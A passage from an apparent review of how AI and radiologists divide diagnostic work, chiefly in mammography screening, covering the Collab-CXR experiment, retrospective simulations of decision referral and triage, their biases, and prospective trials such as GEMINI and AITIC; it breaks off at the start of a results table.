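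Rajpurkar also worked on the experiment that provides the most detailed evidence for this view, in which Agarwal and colleagues collected the Collab-CXR readings. The 227 radiologists assessed chest radiographs of Stanford patients under four conditions, with the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most radiologists saw each patient once. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without and then with the AI's predictions. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

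On the two broad findings in the main analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions helped the radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and harmed their performance when it was uncertain. This strongly supports hiding the score on deferred cases, where the AI is least certain.

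Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log odds of the final judgement = b × AI evidence + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Here, the AI evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have weights b and d equal to 1, and would count as AI evidence only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI evidence and 0.88 for their own readings. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same image.

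Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction is ten times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence were entirely new, the correct answer would be 71%. If the prediction were based only on the shadow she had already considered, it would still be 20%. With the estimated weights, she arrives at 35% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also makes this overlap between human and AI evidence central to its theory of when AI advice improves or impairs judgement.

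Because of these errors, radiologists seldom see the AI's output in the best division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues calculated (see the section on theory). They assumed that a radiologist's read costs $10 and that a false positive is half as bad as a false negative. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI should decide nearly every case if a false negative costs less than $100. If it costs much more, humans should take part in 51% of cases. The most accurate division had a lower total cost of errors than unassisted radiologists and saved $4.90 of the $10 per patient. Even if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly and a false negative cost $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a human would not change the answer in those cases.

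The calculation considers one finding at a time, but clearing a chest radiograph requires ruling out every important finding. It also relies on assessments of unsorted cases, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that dividing cases between AI and radiologists might change what radiologists expect of the cases they receive.

The MASAI trial is the best counterexample to the claim that AI assistance fails. Conti and colleagues report that its AI-supported readers found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and did not recall more women. Because the AI also decided how many people read each examination, the trial can't isolate the effect of the AI's marks. But it shows that radiologists can work well with AI output in front of them, so a general failure of assistance can't be the reason for giving AI and radiologists separate roles.

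### Changed standards and lost practice

The main objection to dividing cases is that readers who see only the harder ones may start to judge them by a different standard and, in time, lose their familiarity with normal anatomy.

There is evidence that readers change their standards with the prevalence of cancer in their list. Besides their own results, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists with a high-prevalence list also seemed to find more cancers and raise more false alarms. They expect fewer of both on a low-prevalence list, which matters for any arrangement in which humans still read the studies the AI considers normal.

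Readers are right to adjust their standard somewhat for a deferred list, because cancer is more common on it, but they may overreact. A deferral is evidence from the AI, and it is based on the same image the radiologist is about to read. If she treats it as an independent warning, she counts some of the same signs twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's predictions.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that readers can benefit from knowing how cases were sorted. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI that estimated the probability that each was true. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest with its estimates, 74.9% of answers were correct. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when people did not see the estimates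 and were told only what share of the statements left to them were true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also considered a one-sided division in which the AI could only confirm statements as true, much like normal triage. They predicted that people would judge 65.3% of the remaining statements correctly if they adjusted to the new mix, compared with 61.2% if they judged them as they had in an unsorted list. Simulations that reuse stored human decisions leave out this adjustment (see "What retrospective simulations can and cannot show"). The prediction is encouraging, but people who can look up a fact have an easier task than a radiologist interpreting an ambiguous shadow.

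Lost practice is harder to assess. None of these experiments could have detected it, because they lasted from a few sessions to a few months, and a radiologist's skill with normal images comes from years of ordinary work. The risk also depends on the setting. In the invented screening table, 4,943 of the 5,000 deferred examinations are from healthy women, so readers would still see far more normal breasts than cancers. They would stop seeing the plainly normal ones, however, and their total volume would fall by half. Readers at a chest radiograph service where most of the remaining studies are abnormal would lose much more of their practice with normal images.

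A programme could mix some cleared examinations back into the reading list without labelling them. The random audit described in the previous section already requires humans to read such cases, so this would add no reads. It would give readers some practice with easy normal images and make them less certain that any given case was a deferral. At an audit rate of 5%, however, it would barely change the prevalence of cancer on the list, so it would do little to keep readers' standards from shifting.

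## Retrospective simulations in breast screening

De Vries and colleagues note that most studies of AI in breast screening use historical data. The results given earlier for CoDoC and the Dutch uncertainty measure come from simulations on such data, using the decisions radiologists made at the time.

### How a simulation works

For each past examination, researchers need the images, each reader's decision, whether the programme recalled the woman, and whether she had cancer. They run the AI on the images and record its scores. They choose thresholds on one part of the data and apply them to another. When the AI decides a case, its result replaces the radiologists' decision. Deferred cases keep the recorded decision. Finally, the researchers count the cancers found, the women recalled and the reads needed.

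Many datasets contain extra cancers because a random sample would include so few. Researchers correct for this by weighting the examinations. If a dataset has every cancer but only a tenth of the normal examinations, each normal examination counts ten times.

If deferred cases go to the usual double reading, the AI can change the outcome only where it overrules the original decision:

| AI's handling | Original decision | Woman with cancer | Woman without cancer |
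|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | Recall | Detected cancer lost | False recall avoided |
| Clears | No recall | No change | No change |
| Defers | Either | No change | No change |
| Recalls | Recall | No change | No change |
| Recalls | No recall | Missed cancer may be found | False recall added |

### Decision referral on German mammograms

Early simulations mostly tested normal triage. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one that also covered extra imaging, such as MRI, for women with high AI scores whose mammograms two radiologists had read as normal. Leibig and colleagues worried that normal triage alone would miss too many cancers, so they proposed decision referral, in which the AI also acts on the examinations it scores as most suspicious.

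The study used 1,193,197 examinations of 453,104 women from eight German screening sites. The researchers trained the AI on data from 70% of the women at six of the sites, chose thresholds on another 15%, and ran a first test on the rest. The other two sites supplied an external test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

The simulation compared the AI with one radiologist, before any consensus meeting. Double reading had found all the cancers in the data, so two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The figures below give the share of those cancers that each arrangement finds. They can show that the AI catches cancers only one reader found, but not that it catches cancers both readers missed.

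In the main version, the team set the lower threshold so that the AI would clear 3% of cancers in the validation data, and the upper threshold so that it would flag 2% of healthy women. The table gives the external test results, in percent, for this version and two others.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2 | 93.4 | – |
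| AI alone | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Decision referral, 5% of cancers cleared, 1% of healthy women flagged | 86.8 | 95.9 | 73.8 |
| Decision referral, 3% cleared, 2% flagged | 89.8 | 94.3 | 63.0 |
| Decision referral, 1% cleared, 5% flagged | 93.3 | 91.0 | 44.5 |

The AI alone found fewer cancers than the radiologist and sent more healthy women to the consensus meeting, but the main version of decision referral did better than either on both measures. Out of 1,000 cancers that double reading had found, it would find 898, compared with 872 for one radiologist. Out of 1,000 healthy women, it would send about 57 to the consensus meeting, compared with 66 for the radiologist. Decision referral works because the AI is much more accurate on the cases it is confident about, with an AUC of 0.982 on those and 0.951 on all examinations.

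The other two versions show how much the results depend on the thresholds. One matches the radiologist's sensitivity, clears nearly three-quarters of examinations and flags far fewer healthy women. The other finds 61 more cancers per 1,000 than the radiologist, but flags 90 healthy women per 1,000.

Vara, the Berlin company that developed the AI, funded the study and employed four of its six authors.

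### The safety net

Leibig and colleagues call the upper threshold a safety net. In the product they had in mind, a radiologist first reads an examination that the AI has scored as highly suspicious, without seeing the AI's result. If she rates it below 3 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, the software warns her that the AI's result differs from hers. She can then change her assessment or keep it. If she has already marked the examination as suspicious, no warning appears.

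The simulation counted every warning as accepted, so Leibig and colleagues argue that radiologists who corrected the AI's errors could only improve on the simulated results. Dismissing false warnings would improve them, but radiologists can also dismiss correct ones. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists recalled fewer than one in twenty of the women whom only the AI had flagged. If they dismissed the safety net's warnings as often, most of the simulated gain in sensitivity would disappear. Radiologists later used decision referral on live cases in PRAIM, the German study published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

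### Seven strategies in three countries

Leibig and colleagues left the second reader and the consensus meeting out of their simulation. Fisches and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, simulated results for the whole programme. They compared seven strategies on 1,657,068 examinations from Germany, 223,603 from the United Kingdom and 22,779 from Sweden. Vara again funded the study and supplied the AI, a later version trained on German data.

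The table covers six of the strategies, with ordinary double reading for comparison.

| Strategy | How the work is divided | Cancers found per 1,000 | Reduction in reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two radiologists read everything | Germany 6.32, UK 8.19 | – |
| Standalone AI | The AI replaces both readers | Germany 6.37 | All initial reads |
| Single reader replacement | The AI replaces one of the two readers | Germany 6.49 | 49% |
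| Normal triaging | The AI clears low scores and radiologists read the rest | No potential for improvement | – |
| Reader-level decision referral | The AI stands in for one reader on confident cases, and the other reads everything | UK 8.24 | 37% |
| Programme-level decision referral | The AI settles confident cases and two radiologists read the rest | Germany 6.85, UK 8.59 | Germany 84%, UK 81% |
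| Deferral to single reader | The AI settles confident cases and one radiologist reads the rest | UK 8.28 | 95% |

Under programme-level decision referral, an 84% reduction in workload means that the AI decides about five in six examinations. With deferral to a single reader, a 95% reduction means that one radiologist sees only about a tenth of examinations.

Programme-level decision referral did best. In Germany, it found about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading and lowered the recall rate from 4.11% to 3.55%. The share of recalled women who had cancer would rise from 15% to 19%. The German gain in detection is statistically well established because the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, 6.61 to 7.11 per 1,000, lies above the double-reading rate. The British gain is less certain because the interval, 8.12 to 9.06, includes double reading's rate of 8.19. In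 Sweden, detection rose by 17.7% with 92% fewer reads and no increase in recalls, but the dataset was much smaller.

The standalone result seems to contradict Leibig and colleagues, whose AI did worse alone than a single radiologist. In this study, the AI alone matched a double-reading programme and recalled fewer women (3.80%). The newer software may be better, but the two studies also count cancers differently. In a simulation, an AI can find more cancers than the programme did only if the data include cancers the programme missed. The data used by Leibig and colleagues included no such cancers, so their AI could not get credit for finding them.

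Even if the AI alone is already as good as double reading, human reading was still very useful on the cases the AI was unsure about. In the German data, decision referral needed 16% of the usual reads, or roughly 320 per 1,000 women. Compared with the AI alone, it found 0.48 more cancers and recalled 2.5 fewer women per 1,000. That is one additional cancer for about every 670 reads, far fewer than the 2,000 reads that a missed cancer was worth in the earlier worked example.

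In *Optimising mammography screening with AI*, a simulation by Elhakim and colleagues gave a similar result. When the AI alone decided the low-risk and high-risk cases and two human readers read the rest, sensitivity improved and the number of reads fell by about half. Replacing the second reader with the AI saved about as much work but lowered sensitivity.

### Why normal triage cannot find more cancers

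Fisches and colleagues concluded that every strategy except normal triaging could improve screening. The reason lies in the method and would apply to any AI. In a simulation, the change in the number of cancers found is

missed cancers the AI recalls − detected cancers the AI clears

Under normal triage the AI never recalls anyone, so the first term is zero. The result is zero at best, and negative whenever the AI clears a cancer that the radiologists had found.

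In these simulations, even an AI that correctly cleared every healthy woman would not increase the number of cancers found. In the invented programme from the first section, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and double reading finds 42 of them. If the AI clears all 9,940 healthy women, the radiologists are left with only the 60 mammograms from women with cancer. The simulation still has them dismiss 18 because they did so the first time, although real radiologists would surely notice that the mix of cases had changed.

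Normal triage can still lower the recall rate, since radiologists would have falsely recalled some of the women it clears. To raise detection, the AI must recall some women itself, or radiologists must read the remaining cases better than before. A simulation can estimate the effect of AI recalls but has to assume how much radiologists' reading would improve, as Bernstein and colleagues did.

Other results fit this account. When de Vries and colleagues modelled different workflows on Scottish cases, triage reduced the number of reads without detecting more cancers, while extra reviews prompted by the AI increased both cancer detection and recalls. Sossavi and colleagues report between 0.41 fewer and 1.03 more cancers detected per 1,000 in studies they class as triage. The increases can't have come from clearance alone. In MASAI, one of those studies, humans read every examination.

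### A test on a million Norwegian examinations

Researchers outside the company, at the Cancer Registry of Norway, hospitals and universities, have also tested Vara's system. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, used data on 1,017,208 examinations from ten Norwegian breast centres between 2004 and 2021. The data include 5,977 cancers found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers, so double reading had a sensitivity of 76.7%.

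The system gives each examination two scores, one for clearing normal cases and one for the safety net. The table shows what would happen if the AI cleared the examinations with the lowest scores and no radiologist read them. The last column compares the first row with clearing nothing and each later row with the one above it, assuming that each clearance saves two reads.

| Share cleared | Screen-detected cancers cleared | Interval cancers cleared | Fall in sensitivity, percentage points | Reads saved per additional detected cancer lost |
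|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 0.3 | 48,400 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 1.4 | 4,700 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 2.6 | 2,200 |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 5.4 | 900 |

The interval cancers do not lower sensitivity in this calculation, because double reading had missed them too. Clearing the first half of examinations reduces sensitivity very little, but the loss rises steeply after that. A programme that gives one missed cancer the same weight as 2,000 reads should clear about 80% of examinations. With similar weights, the best threshold for Mirai on American mammograms cleared only 29%. The American centre would save one read per examination cleared instead of two, but much of the difference probably comes from the AI systems.

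Of the 107 lost cancers in the lowest 70%, 12 were clear enough that both radiologists gave them at least 3 out of 5. Hovda and colleagues think the AI should most likely have scored these higher. Another 40 were borderline even for the radiologists, one of whom gave a 1 and the other a 2.

The safety net would not have caught the cancers that the AI wrongly cleared. None of the 200 cancers cleared at the 80% level had a safety-net score in the top 10%, because the two scores nearly always agree. The safety net therefore protects mainly against cancers that radiologists miss.

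The 1% of examinations with the highest safety-net scores included 147 interval cancers. The programme had already recalled 21 of the women with these cancers and found nothing, so direct recall by the AI could detect at most 126 more cancers. If the AI also cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, it would lose 107 cancers, leaving a net gain of no more than 19.

Recalling the top 3% would include 344 interval cancers, 226 of which both radiologists had scored as negative. Even if recall revealed all 344, the net gain over double reading would be 237 cancers, or 4%. That is about half the gain Fisches and colleagues calculated for Germany, although the programmes and thresholds differ. The extra recalls would also find cancer much less often, since about 39% of women in the top 1% had cancer, compared with only 4% of those between the top 2% and the top 3%.

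Sending the top 1% to the consensus meeting would take less work. Most of these examinations would go there anyway, so the share discussed would rise only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Those at the meeting would then see 96 interval cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, but they would have to recognise them as suspicious.

The pattern also appears with software other than Vara's. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) tested ScreenPoint's Transpara on 122,969 Norwegian examinations. According to Larsen's summary of the study, the AI could halve the number of reads with a detection rate of 5.9 to 6.0 per 1,000, compared with 6.1 for double reading.

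### Tomosynthesis and second reads

In their July 2026 commentary on AI as a triage partner, Yao and Chae discuss two more retrospective studies. In one, Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations from the Norwegian programme. Clearing the lowest-scoring examinations could reduce reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The larger Norwegian study found that 1.8% would be missed at the same level, but the comparison is weak because 2.7% would be only about five cancers at the usual Norwegian detection rate. Also giving the AI a woman's earlier images did not significantly change its accuracy.

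The other study, by Tourasse and colleagues, tested a more cautious division in the French programme. According to the trial registration that Syfrah reproduces, a radiologist had already judged every mammogram normal or benign. The AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist needed to read each one.

Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports what appear to be the results of this study. The AI rated 76.6% of the 55,589 mammograms as low risk. An additional 183 recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes these recalls to the AI, but they more likely came from the original second readers, since the AI is unlikely to have recalled a woman it rated as low risk.

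If so, skipping the second read for low-risk mammograms would have saved about 42,600 reads and missed one cancer. That looks like an excellent tradeoff, comparable to clearing the first half of the Norwegian examinations. With only 12 cancers, however, the true share in the low-risk group could be anywhere from almost none to nearly 40%.

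## What retrospective simulations can and cannot show

A retrospective simulation changes who decides each case and keeps everything else as it was. Its result therefore depends on assumptions about readers, diagnoses, thresholds, images and consensus meetings. Some of these assumptions make an AI workflow look better than it would be in practice, and others worse.

### Readers decide as they did before

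Readers who know that cancer is more common among their cases tend to find more cancers and raise more false alarms, so a simulation that reuses their old decisions probably understates both. If the readers would also see the AI's marks, the simulation could overstate or understate them.

Some simulations use stored decisions in place of readings that nobody made. In *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence*, Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2025) proposed that radiologists read only a "synthetic" mammogram when the AI's score is low. Software produces this flat image from a tomosynthesis scan, and reading it takes about half as long as reading the scan. Their data came from a trial in Malmö that had no synthetic images, so they used the radiologists' readings of ordinary mammograms instead.

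In the preferred version, one radiologist would read the flat synthetic image for the lowest-scoring 70% of women, and two would read the full scan for the rest. This would find 122 cancers among 14,772 women, against 95 for double reading of ordinary mammograms, with slightly less reading time. Only 6 of the 122 cancers come from the substituted readings, so the total would barely change if synthetic images were worse. Any simulation is worth checking this way, because a doubtful assumption matters little if few of the cancers depend on it.

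### Disease is known only where someone looked

When radiologists recall a woman, further tests show whether she has cancer. A woman whom only the AI flagged got a normal result at the time and had no further tests. If she had cancer, the simulation counts the AI's flag as a false alarm unless the cancer was found during follow-up.

Suppose the AI flags 100 women whom the radiologists did not recall, and 20 of them have cancer. Six of the 20 develop symptoms before the next screen, and doctors diagnose another six at that screen. The other eight have slow-growing tumours or have moved away.

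| Follow-up in the simulation | Flags counted as cancers | Flags counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Up to the next screen | 6 | 94 |
| Including the next screen | 12 | 88 |
| Investigation of all 100 women | 20 | 80 |

The simulation counts every cancer that would be lost when the AI clears a case, because radiologists had already found those cancers. But incomplete verification hides some of the extra cancers that the AI's recalls would find, so the simulation makes decision referral look worse than it is.

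AuntMinnie describes a case from Córdoba, Spain, in which AI marked a mass with spiky edges in a 66-year-old woman, but no radiologist recalled her. Four months later she felt a lump, and the mammogram and biopsy that followed revealed a 6 mm invasive cancer where the AI had placed its mark. The lump was unrelated to the cancer. Without it, the mark would have counted as a false alarm in the data, at least until her next screen.

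Longer follow-up introduces an error in the other direction, because it also picks up cancers that were not visible at screening. A study may credit the AI with detecting one of these cancers when it flagged the woman for an unrelated reason. The system that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged 25% of women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the right spot in only 58% of those it flagged, or about 15% of all women with interval cancers. Since the system flagged 6.5% of all women, it would have flagged six or seven in every hundred women with interval cancers by chance.

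Reported accuracy also depends heavily on the length of follow-up. The same AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the original screen, and 54.1% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

Records can be incomplete even when follow-up is long enough. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases lacked some interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service's interval cancer rate matched the one recorded in the national system. They also replaced women under 67 who had neither a later screen nor a cancer diagnosis with women who did. This replacement makes the label "healthy" more reliable, but they acknowledge that it may have excluded women who find it hard to attend regularly.

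### Thresholds and future images

Tuning a threshold on the test data makes the AI look better than it is, as explained earlier. Picking the best of many workflows after seeing the results has the same effect, even if every threshold was fixed beforehand, because the best result is probably due in part to luck. GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, compared 17 workflows. To guard against this problem, the team specified all 17 and chose a primary one before collecting any data.

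A simulation also assumes that future images will resemble the stored ones. Scores can drift up or down, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. The thresholds in GEMINI came from an earlier retrospective study at the same site, where the AI had flagged 13.0% of women. In GEMINI it flagged 14.6%. The vendor had recommended recalibration first, but there was no time for it.

The human results had changed too. Routine screening found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in the earlier study, and recalled 4.5% of women, down from 5.0%. De Vries and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including longer gaps between screens after the pandemic and readers who knew they were part of a study. The human results used in a simulation can therefore go out of date, as the AI results can. The Scottish service also paused changes to its mammography machines during the study, so drift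 in an ordinary service could well be larger.

### AI recalls survive the consensus meeting

Many simulations count a cancer as found once the AI flags it, although in most European programmes a consensus meeting or an arbiter could still overrule the flag. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using their AI as the second reader would raise cancer detection before arbitration by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at services that arbitrate only disagreements.

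The same research programme then tested the effect of arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used stored cases from 45,602 women at two of the services. They had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases under each service's usual rules. Some cases had first opinions from two humans, and others from one human and the AI. The table gives the percentage of cancers flagged before arbitration and recalled after it.

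| Cancers | Two humans: before | Two humans: after | Human and AI: before | Human and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 100 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4 | 5.9 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| Found at the next screen (235) | 12.8 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 |
| All (723) | 55.7 | 48.0 | 65.4 | 49.2 |

Arbitration reduced the AI's advantage from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2 (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The remaining advantage amounts to about nine additional cancers, a gain of 3%, whereas the companion simulation had predicted a gain of nearly 18% or more.

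The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had flagged. They often had good reason, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known location. They also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. A simulation without a consensus step therefore overstates both detection and false recalls.

The results for cancers found at the original screen show another bias, against the AI. The original programme found 100% of these cancers by definition, but when new arbiters repeated the decision after two human reads, they recalled only 92.6%. A simulation that keeps the recorded decisions therefore compares the AI with a human detection rate of 100% for these cancers. Another group of radiologists would also have missed some of the cancers that the AI misses in such a simulation.

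The pairs in this study knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions, and real arbiters might be more cautious.

### Prediction and outcome in Córdoba

Radiologists at Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba simulated autonomous clearance and later tried it prospectively, so the prediction can be compared with the outcome. José Luis Raya-Povedano and colleagues published the simulation as *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021). It used 15,987 paired examinations, in which each woman had both an ordinary mammogram and tomosynthesis, and included 98 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers.

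In the simulated workflow, the AI cleared the least suspicious examinations and the rest kept their original readings. If the AI rated an examination as very suspicious and the radiologists had not recalled the woman, the simulation counted her as recalled. With tomosynthesis, reading time fell from 568 hours to 156, recalls fell from 706 to 588, and cancers found rose from 92 to 95.

The simulation also compared AI-sorted tomosynthesis with double reading of ordinary mammograms. The AI-sorted workflow took 156 hours instead of 222 and found 95 cancers instead of 76. Most of the gain in cancers found comes from the better images, since double reading of tomosynthesis without AI found 92.

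The later trial included 31,301 women. The French website cancer.fr gives its results, which the table sets beside the predictions.

| | Predicted change in workload | Actual change in workload | Predicted change in recall rate | Actual change in recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mammography | −71.5% | −62.1% | −16.9% | Up (by 1.3 percentage points) |
| Tomosynthesis | −72.5% | −65.5% | −16.7% | Stable |
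| Both together | – | −63.6% | – | +14.8% |

The workload prediction was roughly right, although radiologists had about 30% more work left than the simulation predicted. Recalls rose, whereas the simulation had predicted a fall. Cancer detection also rose by 15.2%, far more than the three additional cancers in the simulation. Both increases would occur if readers recalled more freely from a sorted list or responded to the AI's marks.

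The increase in recalls must have come from the examinations that the AI did not clear, because clearing examinations can't increase recalls. Differences between the women can't explain the increase, because every examination in the trial went through both the standard and the AI workflow, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes the AI.

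However, the trial did not test exactly what the simulation had modelled. The simulation used version 1.6 of Transpara, and the trial used version 1.7. The simulation also reused decisions that radiologists had made without AI, whereas AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists in the trial double-read the remaining cases with AI support. The trial examined different women with each type of imaging, 17,333 with ordinary mammography and 13,968 with tomosynthesis.

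The readers had changed as well. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, studied a year of screening in Córdoba, from March 2021 to March 2022, in which radiologists already used AI as decision support. With so many changes, nobody can tell how much of the error in the recall prediction came from assuming that readers would behave as before. But AI support changes how readers decide, and the simulation could not represent this.

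### GEMINI: one live workflow and many simulated ones

GEMINI reduced some of these problems by running part of the AI workflow live and simulating the rest on the same 10,889 women. In the live part, senior readers reviewed the AI's alerts about women whom double reading had not recalled. The AI also processed every examination in the background, so the team could simulate other workflows afterwards.

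| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| 11 more cancers and 55 more recalls from reviewing the AI's alerts | Live |
| 10 more cancers and 45 more recalls if the alerts use a stricter threshold | Live outcomes, simulated threshold |
| 37% fewer reads and 12.2% fewer recalls if the AI replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader agree not to recall | Simulated |
| 10.4% more cancers, 0.8% fewer recalls and up to 31% fewer reads in the primary workflow, which combines the alerts with this replacement | Extra cancers live, savings simulated |

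The claim that the primary workflow would leave the recall rate unchanged rests on adding a measured rise of 11.3% to a simulated fall of 12.2%. The fall is less certain, because first readers might behave differently if they knew that the AI would usually be the only check on a decision not to recall. The saving in reads drops from 31% when one person reviews each alert to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three.

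The live part shows how wrong a simulation of the alerts could have been. If a simulation had treated each of the AI's 1,345 alerts as a recall, the total number of recalls would have nearly quadrupled. The readers dismissed 1,290 of the alerts, mostly because the marked area looked benign or had not changed since earlier images. Some of the women whose alerts were dismissed may still turn out to have cancer.

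The stricter alert threshold is unusually safe to simulate because it selects only from women whose images the senior readers had already reviewed, so the readers' decisions and the women's diagnoses are on record. A looser threshold would also raise alerts about women whom nobody had reviewed, and the simulation would lack some of this information for them.

In all 17 workflows, a human first reader still reads every examination, so none of them clears a woman by AI alone. GEMINI therefore provides only indirect evidence about autonomous clearance.

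### Simulated readers who respond to the AI

Researchers can also simulate how readers respond to the AI. A group working with BreastScreen Victoria, an Australian state's screening programme, did this with 149,105 examinations of 92,839 women. They first assumed that readers ignore the AI. The table compares three workflows with ordinary double reading.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Unnecessary recalls | Human reads |
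|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of the two readers | +33 | −354 | −48% |
| Decision referral, with double reading in the middle | +25 | −779 | −81% |
| One reader for the lowest-scoring 90%, two for the rest | −35 | +425 | −46% |

The workflow that assigns one reader to low-score cases looks clearly worst. This is almost inevitable when the simulation keeps readers' decisions fixed, because the workflow then only removes a reader from most cases.

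The group then had the simulated readers switch to the AI's answer in up to half of all disagreements. In one version they switched only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third whether it was right or wrong. If readers accepted 15% of the AI's corrections, the workflow that had come last matched double reading. If they accepted half, its sensitivity was about 83%, compared with 79.8% for double reading, and it had the greatest potential of any workflow. But if readers adopted half of the AI's errors and none of its corrections, sensitivity fell to about 73%.

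Replacing one reader depended much less on how people respond to the AI, because only the arbiter sees its output. Arbiters could switch to the AI's answer in roughly 30% of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right, before sensitivity fell below that of double reading. Decision referral fell between these two in how much it depended on people's responses, and a programme can reduce that dependence by hiding the AI's output.

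The ranking therefore depends on a number that the stored data don't contain. The best available evidence is from MASAI, in which the AI was also used to decide between one reader and two, and more cancers were found than with double reading. A simulation that held reader performance fixed would probably have led researchers to reject that design.

The model's arbiter is another weak point. The group gave it a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 56.3%, the averages for real third readers in Victoria. This is better than reusing the replaced reader's old decision, since readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers. However, real third readers mostly see cancers that another human has noticed. In the London study, the first human reader, the AI or both had flagged 44 women with interval cancers, and the arbiters recalled only 12 of them. The model therefore probably overestimates how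 well the workflow performs when the AI replaces a reader. Decision referral depends less on the arbiter because the AI recalls the most suspicious cases directly.

### What simulations do well

Simulations are good for rejecting poor designs when the doubtful assumptions can't plausibly change the result. Dahlblom and colleagues also simulated the reverse of their preferred workflow, with two readers for low-scoring women and one for high-scoring women. The reverse workflow found 114 cancers instead of 122 and took more reading time. It would save time only if a tomosynthesis scan took over 2.3 times as long to read as a flat image. Published estimates are mostly between 1.7 and 2, so there is little reason to test the reverse workflow in a trial.

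Rejecting a design based on a retrospective simulation is less safe when the design looks bad only because the simulated readers can't improve. For example, normal triage never finds more cancers in such a simulation, but detection rose in Córdoba when radiologists read a sorted list with AI support.

Simulations can also compare strategies efficiently, because they can apply each one to the same women. A randomised trial can usually test only one or two workflows, and chance differences between its groups add noise. In GEMINI, each of the 17 workflows handled the same 106 cancers that routine screening had found, so a difference between two simulated workflows can't be due to one having easier cases.

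Stored cases can also help researchers decide how large a trial needs to be. When two workflows handle the same women, only the cancers found by exactly one workflow reveal a difference in detection. De Vries and colleagues expected the primary AI workflow alone to find 3.0% of the cancers and routine screening alone to find 1.9%. With those rates, 65 cancers would give them a 91.5% chance of showing that the AI workflow's detection was no more than 10% worse in relative terms. At the site's earlier detection rate, they would need to screen about 8,100 women to find that many cancers. If they had expected the workflows to disagree on twice as many cancers, with the same difference in detection, they would have needed roughly twice as many women.

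## Prospective studies in breast screening

AITIC, the trial that followed the Córdoba simulation, is the closest thing so far to a live test of autonomous clearance in breast screening. It ran from March 2022 to January 2024 and was open to women aged 50 to 71 without breast implants or symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that women were randomly assigned to ordinary mammography or tomosynthesis. Differences between the two types of image are therefore unlikely to come from differences between the women.

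### Two strategies for every woman

In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, another copy of the registry entry, describes these reads as independent and without consensus. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared examinations it scored from 1 to 7 out of 10, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

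Since every woman went through both strategies, nobody depended on the AI's clearance. OncoDaily gives the results for all 31,301 women:

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
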